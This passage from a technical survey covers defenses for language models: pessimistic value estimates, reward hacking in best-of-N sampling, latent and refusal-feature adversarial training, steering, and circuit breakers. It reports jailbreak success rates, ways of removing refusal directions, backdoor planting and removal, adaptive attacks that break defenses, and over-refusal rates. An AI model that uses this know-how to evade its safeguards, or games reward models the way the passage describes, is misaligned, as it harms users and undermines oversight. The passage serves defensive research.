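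But the comparison comes from a paper promoting a competitor, Advis, and it used rewritten code for every defense. The paper reports that the usual stability term was not added to the other methods, although its pseudocode for WocaR-RL includes a weighted version of that term. If the term was switched off, the paper tested an incomplete version of WocaR-RL. In the worked example, stability brings the estimate back from 2.8 to 10.

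Andam and colleagues found problems with the original code too. It left out the weights for important states, and it computed 𝒜_adv for changes of only 0.01, while the attackers in the robot tests could make changes of 0.05 to 0.15. An estimate computed this way would ignore most of what the attacker could do. The good results in 2022 may therefore come more from the stability term than from pessimism. Liang and colleagues' own experiments on Hopper are evidence against this, because WocaR-RL without that term still did better than the attack-trained agents. The disagreement will probably last until someone outside both teams tests the complete method against the larger set of attackers.

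Advis is also a pessimistic method that trains without attackers, so the retest doesn't count against that approach in general. It uses network bounds to construct a worst-case version of the policy, then reweights recorded experience to estimate how it would have performed. If the worst-case policy would take a recorded action with probability 0.2 and the ordinary policy took it with probability 0.8, the weight is 0.25. Three such actions in a row give a weight of about 0.016. Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots, but on Hopper its normal reward was only 2,600, compared with 3,317 for WocaR-RL. Its worst-case lead over PA-ATLA on Walker was small compared with the variation in both results.

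Other researchers have built on WocaR-RL or tried to improve it. *RAT* (2024) introduces attacks that steer an agent toward a behavior the attacker wants. It also introduces two defenses against them, one modeled on ATLA and one on WocaR-RL. Both defenses made simulated robot arms substantially more robust. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) tries to reduce the difference between an agent's reward with and without an attack. Andam and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it hadn't converged after 2 million steps.

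### Reward hacking in language models

A flawed value estimate can make a language model's answers worse even without an outside attacker. Developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers, as a stand-in for true quality. In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes *N* answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Generating more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates. Selecting an overrated answer in this way is a form of reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then falls.

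Suppose one answer in a thousand is terrible but gets the highest possible score. With 10 samples, the chance of drawing at least one such answer is about 1%. With 5,000 samples, it is over 99%, so best-of-*N* will almost certainly choose one, finding the flaw in the scoring much as a persistent attacker would.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how fast this happens. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the gap between best-of-*N* and an ideal way of choosing answers is at most about

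$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}.$$

*C* measures how rarely the language model produces the ideal answers. If ideal answers make up a tenth of its output and are all equally good, *C* is 10. ε_RM is the reward model's typical error on the language model's usual answers. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The right *N* depends on quantities that vary by prompt and that the developer usually doesn't know.

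Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely the selection can make any answer. It aims to choose answer *y* with probability

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where π_ref is the model's usual probability of writing *y*, and *r̂* is the estimated reward. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β keeps the choice closer to the model's usual behavior.

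To continue the example, suppose the terrible answer scores 1.0, a tenth of the answers are good and score 0.8, and the rest score 0.3. With β = 0.05, λ is about 0.31. The terrible answer becomes about 14 times as likely, but its probability is still only 1.4%. The good answers get the other 98.6%, and drawing more samples doesn't change these proportions.

With the right β and enough samples, the gap is at most a constant times ε_RM√*C*, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller gap from the same information. The guarantee requires the reward model to be fairly accurate on the language model's usual answers, but nobody has to know which answers the reward model overrates.

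In experiments, pessimism helped most when the reward model was poor. With the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 samples per question, best-of-*N* lowered a small model's score on school math problems by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-*N* did slightly better than pessimism. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant, and each comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method, which favored it.

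### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this approach too conservative, because it discourages all unusual answers, including unusually good ones. They instead subtract a penalty from each answer's score:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

*T* holds the reward model's activations when it processes prompt *x* and answer *y*. *P* is a second network trained on the language model's ordinary answers to predict these activations. Its predictions should be poor for unfamiliar answers, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training needs no examples of reward hacking.

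On the school math problems, best-of-*N* accuracy peaked at 79.3% but was only 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it was 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the predictor hadn't trained on, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%, so the penalty helped but couldn't make such a bad reward model useful.

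The penalty can be too small, unlike a computed bound. Yu and colleagues found that more elaborate predictors matched the activations more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers well. Their proof that the method beats best-of-*N* covers only a simplified linear setting.

Another option is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its pessimistic score is 0.2. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

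### Pessimism and jailbreaks

No one seems to have published a test of pessimistic value estimates against jailbreaks, although one would be easy to miss in a field this busy. The main experiments in both language-model papers measure whether models answer ordinary questions correctly. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but leave adversarial prompts to future work.

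This protection may not carry over to jailbreaks. Reward hacking happens when selection favors a rare answer to an ordinary prompt, but a jailbreak changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the reward model's error on the given prompt, so an attacker could look for prompts where that error is large. Their method also stays close to the model's usual answers to the prompt it receives. If a jailbreak makes 95% of those answers harmful, a refusal becomes unusual, and a more cautious β makes the method less likely to choose it.

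Yu and colleagues' penalty might do better, because their predictor learns in advance what ordinary answers look like and could flag a harmful one as unfamiliar. An adaptive attacker would try to get harmful answers that resemble ordinary ones, and there is no bound on how often that would work.

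## Latent adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training perturbs a language model's embeddings, while latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at one or more hidden layers. An optimizer generates the perturbations, so the trainer needs no attack prompts. Earlier researchers had used the method mainly to defend against small pixel changes with little compute. Casper and colleagues asked whether it also protects against failures that developers haven't foreseen.

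### Perturbing a hidden layer

Suppose *f* is the part of the network that turns an input into activations at the chosen layer, and *g* is the part that turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training perturbs the output of *f* instead:

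$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

As in Mądry's method, the trainer looks for the worst δ with gradient steps. After training, the model runs without perturbations.

For example, a chatbot might internally score how harmful a request looks and refuse when the score is above 2. If a plain harmful request scores 5, a user has to find wording that lowers the score by at least 3 to get past it. Such wording may exist even if the developer's search never finds it. The latent adversary can subtract 3 from the score directly, without finding the wording. Training then teaches the chatbot to refuse even when the score is low, by relying on other signs of harm.

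Casper and colleagues give two reasons why latent adversarial training might work against unknown attacks. Deeper layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to find among all possible inputs may be easier to find there. The perturbations can also produce activations that no known input produces. However, no input can produce some of these activations, and a network may lose accuracy by learning to resist them. The perturbations are used only for training, and the method isn't meant to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

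### Held-out attacks and backdoors

Casper and colleagues tried the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. They first poisoned the training data to plant backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data while perturbing either its input (for text, the embeddings) or a hidden layer. The fine-tuning included neither the triggers nor the attacks used for testing.

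The image experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Varying the perturbation size and the stopping point gave many versions of the network, with different accuracies on normal and attacked pictures. The best combinations of the two accuracies formed a curve, and each method was scored by how much it increased the area under it. On the 18 held-out attack types, the increase was 68% greater with hidden-layer perturbations than with input perturbations. It was also 68% greater for backdoors triggered by a patch on the picture, but only 1.5% greater for backdoors triggered by natural features.

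The 68% is a ratio between two gains, not a 68-point rise in accuracy under attack. The baseline was also weak, because training on input perturbations made most of the networks less robust to the held-out attacks, although Kang and colleagues had found that such training can help against these kinds of attack.

The text classifier was DeBERTa, a 24-layer language model trained to recognize descriptions of people being injured. On human-written attacks, the gain from perturbing a hidden layer was only 1.1% greater than that from perturbing embeddings.

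For text generation, the team planted the same eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B in two experiments with different datasets. Latent training removed the backdoors better with one dataset, and embedding-space training did better with the other, BeaverTails. With some settings, both methods made backdoors more entrenched, as did random perturbations. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has weakened or strengthened the backdoor.

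The results also depend on which layer the trainer perturbs. Layer 3 worked best in the text classifier, but the team appears to have compared layers using the same human-written attacks as in the main test. If so, those attacks influenced the choice of layer even though they were absent from training. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They acknowledge that latent adversarial training is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more work to configure, and that they know of no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

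### Targeted perturbations against jailbreaks

In these experiments, the perturbation could push the model toward any wrong output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead push it toward a particular harmful answer. For a request *x* with a refusal *c* and a harmful answer *r*, the adversary chooses δ to minimize

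$$-\log p\big(r\mid f(x)+\delta\big)-\log\Big(1-p\big(c\mid f(x)+\delta\big)\Big),\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with *c* and *r* swapped, plus a term that preserves its behavior in ordinary conversations. Each training example was a plain harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, all written by other language models. The team perturbed four layers spread through the network and, in its main version, the embeddings.

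On Llama 3 8B, the team compared this version with refusal training, which uses the same requests and answers without perturbations. All the attacks in the table were held out. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
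| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The Llama 3 experiments didn't include a version that perturbed only the embeddings, so these figures don't show how much perturbing the hidden layers added. In an earlier experiment on Llama 2, latent adversarial training matched or beat R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, on all but one measure and used less than 1/700 of the computation. Untargeted perturbations did about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

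Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found higher attack success rates for the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, they measured 20.7% for PAIR and 9.1% for GCG, using different requests and judges.

Its false refusal rate is even less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones. On XSTest, Yu and colleagues reported a 2% refusal rate, while the *MixAT* tests gave 36% for what appears to be the same model. Yu and colleagues used judges trained to recognize unsafe answers, not refusals, which may explain part of the gap.

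No one in these studies designed an attack specifically to defeat the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did jailbreak it by hand, though they describe this as relatively difficult.

Targeted training did better against backdoors. The team tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors for a competition. The trainer knew that a trigger made each model harmful, but not what the trigger was. With the trigger present, a scoring model rated one of the five at −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised the score only to −8.7, but adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7. All five models improved greatly. These backdoors may have weakened, while some in Casper's experiments became stronger, because the trainer knew roughly what behavior to look for.

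Sheshadri and colleagues hoped the method would remove harmful abilities instead of merely suppressing them. They tested this on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. Retraining on just two examples recovered 75% of the lost performance on average, or 60% if the training to forget had included latent perturbations, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

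### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues replace the search for a perturbation with a simple calculation. They average a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and call the difference between the averages the refusal feature:

$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}h(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}h(x)$$

With *r̂* as the same direction scaled to length 1, the next formula removes that direction from the activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

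$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal feature from the model's activations on a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recalculates the feature every four steps because the feature shifts as the weights change. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless questions from XSTest, but no jailbreaks.

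The team chose the perturbation by studying real attacks. In three models, four kinds of jailbreak moved the activations in a direction much closer to the reverse of the refusal feature than chance would predict. When the team reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the successful jailbreaks stopped working, which shows that those jailbreaks needed to suppress the feature to work. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) also found that seven jailbreak methods all moved activations past a boundary beyond which models become less sensitive to harm.

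Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. This is less convincing, because they compared it with 99 random directions per request. Random perturbations are usually weak attacks, so beating them doesn't show that removing the feature is close to the worst case.

The table gives results on two of the three models. The first figure in each cell is the average success rate of GCG, PAIR, an automated attack called AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. The second is the success rate of an attack that removes the refusal feature from inside the model. The third is the false refusal rate on 100 XSTest questions kept out of training.

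| Training | Llama 3 8B: text attacks / feature removal / false refusals | Mistral 7B: text attacks / feature removal / false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.6% / 53.3% / 2.8% | 70.9% / 85.6% / 7.6% |
| R2D2 (trained on GCG attacks) | 12.4% / 43.9% / 9.8% | 27.2% / 44.6% / 20.0% |
| Continuous training | 9.2% / 36.5% / 3.4% | 27.0% / 67.2% / 16.4% |
| Targeted latent training | 9.0% / 45.0% / 2.0% | not tested |
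| ReFAT | 7.8% / 10.4% / 2.4% | 18.4% / 21.1% / 11.6% |

ReFAT resists text attacks clearly better than the other defenses on Mistral and slightly better on Llama 3. Its biggest advantage is against feature removal, but it simulates this attack in training, so that result is little evidence of how it handles unseen attacks. It also uses much less compute per training step, with 2.5 passes through the model compared with 22 for continuous or latent training and 2,572 for R2D2.

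Yu and colleagues didn't redesign their attacks to exploit weaknesses in ReFAT. Some GCG attacks still worked, often when the model answered in another language or in slang. They suggest this is because they calculated the refusal feature from instructions in ordinary English.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, criticize ReFAT for treating all parts of the feature as equally important. They remove only the parts that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. To reduce false refusals, they also adjust the activations of requests that a classifier labels harmless but suspicious-looking. An adaptive attacker might try to get a harmful request labeled this way, so the adjustment needs its own test.

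### What latent training does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the standard Llama 2 7B with versions trained on untargeted perturbations of the embeddings or of the fourth layer. They found that removing one direction did more damage after latent training. If the training had taught the model to rely on many signs of harm, the damage should have been smaller.

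The team measured how activations differed between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after latent training, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% after embedding-space training. Latent training had therefore made the model's representation of refusal more concentrated.

They then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained model refused 16.9%, the standard model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, but the embedding-trained model was clearly more resistant. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective against all three models.

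This attack weakens the argument that hidden-layer perturbations make refusal depend on more signals, but it requires white-box access, so it doesn't show that the latent-trained model is easier to jailbreak with text. The targeted version in Yu's table has a similar weakness, since removing the feature still worked 45% of the time.

### Simulating jailbreaks without a target

Targeted training pushes toward one prepared answer per request, and ReFAT removes one direction. *Steering Beyond the Support* searches for many directions at once, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a small separate network, *φ*, to give high values to activations that lead to refusals and lower values to others. When the chatbot is in use, the defense moves its activations *h* uphill on this function in several small steps:

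$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,\nabla\varphi(h)$$

The step size is η, and the gradient ∇φ points in the direction where φ rises fastest. Training makes φ nearly flat around harmless requests, so they hardly move, and steep around simulated jailbreaks.

The method simulates a jailbreak by adding a direction to the activations of a refused request that strongly changes the activations in later layers. It repeatedly searches for directions that the current φ handles badly and trains φ on them. The training data include harmful requests but no jailbreak prompts.

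*Steering Beyond the Support* reports that, in tests covering six types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 14.9% to 4.0% on Llama 3 8B, from 59.7% to 5.3% on Mistral 7B and from 33.3% to 4.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. With targeted latent training, the rates were 5.1%, 6.7% and 5.8%, respectively.

AlphaSteer, a steering method that learns from known jailbreaks, did almost as well, at 5.4%, 5.9% and 4.5%. But when it learned from only some of the six jailbreak types on Mistral, the success rate of the types left out rose above 30%. This is the best argument for simulating jailbreaks, because a defender never has examples of every type.

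The false refusal rate was 16% to 23% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. This is still high for a general assistant, though latent training and circuit breakers (another activation-based defense) refused about 30% to 80% of them. Some of the training requests also came from OR-Bench, so the rate may differ on other harmless requests.

The paper also tests adaptive attacks on Mistral. Ordinary GCG succeeded 7.1% of the time, rising to 12.6% when the attacker optimized the prompts against the defended model. An attacker who also tried to flatten φ, so that the defense would stop steering, reached 15.5%. The undefended rate was 63.3%, so the defense still stopped most attacks, but knowing how it worked more than doubled the attacker's success. Both adaptive attacks were versions of GCG, and a different kind of attack might do better.

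In a later paper by an overlapping team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, use a similar search to train the language model itself. They add each of *K* directions at an early layer and record the average shift it causes at a later one. With these shifts as the columns of a matrix *C*, they choose the directions that maximize its nuclear norm:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\lVert C\rVert_*,\qquad\lVert v_k\rVert_2=1$$

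The nuclear norm is higher when shifts are large and differ from one another. Two identical shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while two shifts of length 3 at right angles have a nuclear norm of 6.

Chen and colleagues report that their simulated attacks produce a wider variety of harmful answers than earlier methods, and that training on them makes models more robust. But the variety of answers is only an indirect measure of coverage, because two jailbreaks can lead to the same harmful answer through different activations, and a defense may detect only one of them.

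### Do the perturbations cover real attacks?

For latent training to cover a jailbreak *x*′ of a request *x* in the strict sense, the jailbreak's activations would have to lie within the perturbation limit:

$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

If this holds, the later layers receive exactly the same activations as they would under one of the allowed perturbations. A model that refuses under all of those perturbations will therefore refuse the jailbreak, however strange its wording. Working inside the network is attractive because two texts with no words in common can still have similar activations.

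None of these studies shows that real jailbreaks meet the condition, and for many jailbreaks it can't be checked directly. A language model has a separate set of activations for each token, and targeted latent training perturbs only the activations for the original request's tokens. A jailbreak that expands a 15-token request to 300 tokens produces activations at 285 positions that the training never perturbed.

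*Steering Beyond the Support* measures coverage more loosely. It identifies the main directions in which the activations of a real type of jailbreak vary, and calculates how much of a simulated activation *h* lies along them:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\lVert P h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

*P* keeps only the part of *h* along those directions. If that part is 0.8 times as long as *h*, coverage is 64%. Coverage rose during training for all six types of jailbreak, while their success rates fell. The trend suggests the simulations were becoming more realistic, but high coverage doesn't mean they included every kind of real attack. If all the simulated activations were at a single point along the right directions, coverage would be 100% even though the defense had trained on only one example.

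The perturbations therefore resemble real attacks, but they are not proven to cover them. Results on held-out attacks show that the resemblance is useful, and Yu's experiment with restoring the refusal feature suggests that it reflects a real mechanism. But researchers observed that mechanism mostly in attacks built to beat undefended models. If a model no longer depends on the refusal feature, attackers have a reason to look for something else to target. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier activation-based defenses that failed once attackers optimized their prompts to keep the activations looking harmless.

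A defense that works on activations can also hold up under adaptive testing. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. On undefended Qwen3 8B, fixed jailbreak templates succeeded 63% of the time and the trained attacker 100%. After activation consistency training, both rates were zero. This is a much harder test than the studies above applied to latent adversarial training. But an attacker that learns from its successes learns little if it never succeeds, so one that starts with a few working jailbreaks might get further.

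## Circuit breakers and activation monitors

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse even when an adversary has disturbed its activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which work after refusal has failed. They change the activations a model uses to write harmful text, so that if an attacker gets the model to start answering, the output turns to gibberish.

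### The two losses

The trainer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Both copies read the same text, and the trainer compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. If *h* stands for the frozen copy's activations and *h*′ for the trained copy's, the loss on a harmful text *x*ₛ is

$$L_s=\max\big\{0,\;\cos\big(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s)\big)\big\}.$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.8, so training pushes the new activations further from the old ones. At 0 or below, the loss is 0 and the pushing stops. Zou and colleagues wanted activations that were useless for continuing the harmful text, and judged right angles to be enough. When they pushed the activations toward one fixed random direction instead, training on Llama 3 8B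 didn't converge.

A model could reach a low loss by scrambling its activations on every text. A second term prevents this by penalizing any change on a harmless text *x*ᵣ:

$$L_r=\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

At step *t* of *T*, the trainer combines the two terms as

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r.$$

For Llama 3, α = 10, so the weight on disrupting harmful activations falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on preserving harmless ones rises from 0 to 5. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

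### Blocking the output instead of the attack

There are endless ways to ask for bomb-making instructions, but the instructions themselves vary much less. Zou and colleagues argue that a defender can therefore cover the harmful outputs without foreseeing the inputs. If the activations behind a harmful answer are the same however the attacker obtains it, disrupting them blocks every attack that would produce that answer. A long answer also gives the defense many chances to interrupt, because the attacker has to keep the model producing harmful content at every step.

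The argument holds only if the training examples cover the harmful outputs. In an experiment in the same paper, the team trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the trained category, but in other categories it depended on how close they were to the training data. Training on cybercrime alone protected less well against other categories than training on broader categories did. Circuit breakers thus replace the problem of unseen attacks with the problem of unseen harmful content, which is still progress because a developer can list dangerous topics more easily than future jailbreaks.

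The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The embedding attack is white-box and sets the input's embeddings directly.

| Attack | Mistral 7B: undefended / R2D2 / circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B: undefended / circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% / 16.5% / 4.9% | 12.4% / 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% / 59.9% / 23.3% | 18.7% / 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% / 7.8% / 11.2% | 44.5% / 2.5% |
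| Prefilling | 95.0% / 46.9% / 4.9% | 84.9% / 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% / 46.3% / 15.7% | 80.4% / 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% / 31.7% / 9.8% | 38.1% / 3.8% |

R2D2, which was trained on GCG, resists it slightly better than circuit breakers do, but circuit breakers do far better on average. They also helped a model that reads images, where white-box changes to the image got harmful answers 91% of the time without circuit breakers and 14% with them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't solve the older problem of adversarial examples. If the attacker only wants an image mislabeled, no label is harmful in itself, so the circuit breaker has nothing to block.

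Circuit breakers had small measured side effects. Llama 3's score on a test of conversational quality fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Its false refusal rate on 500 real user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, while R2D2's rate was 10.6%. Harmless requests that look harmful are a much harder test, and circuit breakers wrongly refused many of them in the OR-Bench comparison.

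### Did the training data contain attacks?

Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic. Nasr and colleagues contradict this by classing it as training against existing attacks, and write that it generates adversarial examples and trains on them.

The harmful part of the training set had about 5,000 pairs of a request and an answer, according to Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, who reused it. A language model without safety training wrote both the short, plain requests and the harmful answers. Zou's team then removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests. The harmless part consisted of ordinary conversations, the XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. (Because XSTest was in the training set, a low false refusal rate on XSTest says little about this defense.)

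Llama 3 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the activations that training is supposed to disrupt. Its training data therefore also included text that gets past the refusal, which the paper describes creating by deleting the request and keeping only the harmful answer. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. An answer without a request is somewhat like a prefilled answer, so prefilling was not a completely new attack for Llama 3. But Mistral's training included no such examples, and the success rate of prefilling against it still fell from 95% to 4.9%.

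Zou and colleagues are right about the training data. It contained harmful content but no jailbreak prompts, and no optimizer searched for attacks during training. Known attacks did influence the method, because the team chose its settings using a fixed set of them from HarmBench. But the criticism by Nasr and colleagues doesn't depend much on their classification. They argue that training on a fixed set of examples, without searching for the worst case during training, gives little protection against an attacker who does search.

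### Retests by other teams

The first doubts concerned the embedding attack. An attacker who can set the embeddings to any value has far more freedom than one limited to typing words, so the attack's 9.6% success rate suggested that it was weak. Schwinn and Geisler re-evaluated the defense in 2024, and *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the finding that circuit breakers are less effective against such attacks.

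The 2025 paper also ran its own embedding attack on Llama 3, using 41 requests and counting the best of six attack settings for each. Against circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on 90% of the requests according to HarmBench's judge, but on only 29% according to a second judge, StrongREJECT. Without the defense, the figures were 100% and 90%. The HarmBench judge's verdict seems to depend largely on the first words of an answer, even if the rest is nonsense. This matters especially for circuit breakers, because when they fail, the answer often starts out harmful and then becomes incoherent.

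Thompson and Sklar's 2024 retest, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, pointed out that the attacks in the original paper all optimized for the same kind of goal. The defended model was moderately vulnerable to attacks with different goals, and a white-box attack guided by the model's internal activations broke it easily. One online commenter replied that if GCG needs four times as many runs per success and still works only some of the time, the defense has done very well against GCG. That is a fair point about the effort GCG requires, but it doesn't address the activation-guided attack.

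Human testers broke circuit breakers far more often than automated attacks did. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers black-box access through a chat window. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes per tester. They succeeded on 51.7% of the requests, whereas six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. A successful human attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

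The testers had an even higher success rate against Llama 3 trained with targeted latent adversarial training, at 75.4%, compared with 10.0% for the automated attacks. They also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a closed model from Zou's team that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Every text attack in the original paper had failed against Cygnet, but those automated attack results come from Zou's team and may reflect a different setup.

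Over 90% of the successful conversations took more than one message. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-message conversations, so most of these attacks fall outside their threat model. They still matter to a chatbot's owner, because chatbots are built for longer conversations. Some testers thought the defense reacted mainly to particular words. They also complained that one burst of gibberish spoiled the rest of a conversation, which would frustrate people with legitimate questions on the same topic.

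Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% success on HarmBench with an attacker that learns from its own attempts, as part of their study of twelve defenses. This result is harder to dismiss because the original evaluation also used requests from HarmBench.

The 2026 honeypot study built a similar learning attacker and tested it on circuit breakers that the team had retrained. On Llama 3 8B, the defense lowered the attacker's average success rate across four judges from 84.9% to 47.4%. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the rate only from 77.3% to 72.8%.

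The judges behind those averages disagreed widely. Against the defended Llama 3, one judge counted 98.0% of attacks as successes, while another, which looked for practically useful help, counted 12.7%. By the second judge's standard, circuit breakers cut the success rate from 66.3% to 12.7% on Llama 3, but only from 60.0% to 44.4% on Qwen3. This attacker was less successful than the one Nasr and colleagues trained, perhaps because of a smaller budget, a different version of the defense or different judging. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, so I would not attribute their 100% success rate to a lenient judge.

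### Later versions

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) replaces the cosine with ordinary distance. Its method, RepBend, pushes the activations on unsafe text as far as possible from their original values. A cosine loss stops pushing once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, but distance has no upper limit, so the trainer has to decide when to stop. The released RepBend model seems to have been pushed too far. When the 2025 contrastive-learning team tested it, its accuracy on school math problems had dropped from 75% to 49%.

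That team's own method uses relative distances. For harmful text, its loss is

$$\max\big\{0,\;d(h',p)-d(h',h)+m\big\},$$

where *p* is the average of the new activations on harmful texts and *m* is a margin. If an activation is 2 units from *p* and 5 units from its old position, a margin of 4 gives a loss of 1. Moving one unit further from the old position brings the loss to zero, and there is nothing to gain by going on. A similar term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from *p*.

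On Llama 3, this successor to circuit breakers reduced the success rate of a strong version of the GCG attack to zero on 80 requests, compared with 13.75% for circuit breakers, and accuracy on school math stayed within about a point of the original model's. Mistral remained more vulnerable than Llama 3, but less vulnerable than it was with circuit breakers. The successor's training data included thousands of harmful examples from collections that contain jailbreak prompts, so its gains don't show how far the original approach can go without training on attacks.

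*Training with Honeypots* stays closer to the original data and aims to make failures less useful. Simko and colleagues had a language model write "honeypot" answers, which look harmful to automated judges but give no workable help. Training penalizes honeypots, but penalizes workable harmful answers more. Against the learning attacker, adding honeypots to circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3 from 72.8% to 55.1% but raised it on Llama 3 from 47.4% to 54.6%. Human raters scored the usefulness of the Qwen3 answers at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, down from 1.95. The team had chosen the settings using embedding attacks, and the best setting for Llama 3 against those attacks apparently worked poorly against the learning attacker.

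*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends a model without changing its weights. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. If the attention stays unusually diffuse, the method weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the activations. It needs no stored examples of a harmful direction. TERM gave better average protection than seven rival methods against seven kinds of jailbreak, with fewer false refusals.

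### Reading activations without changing them

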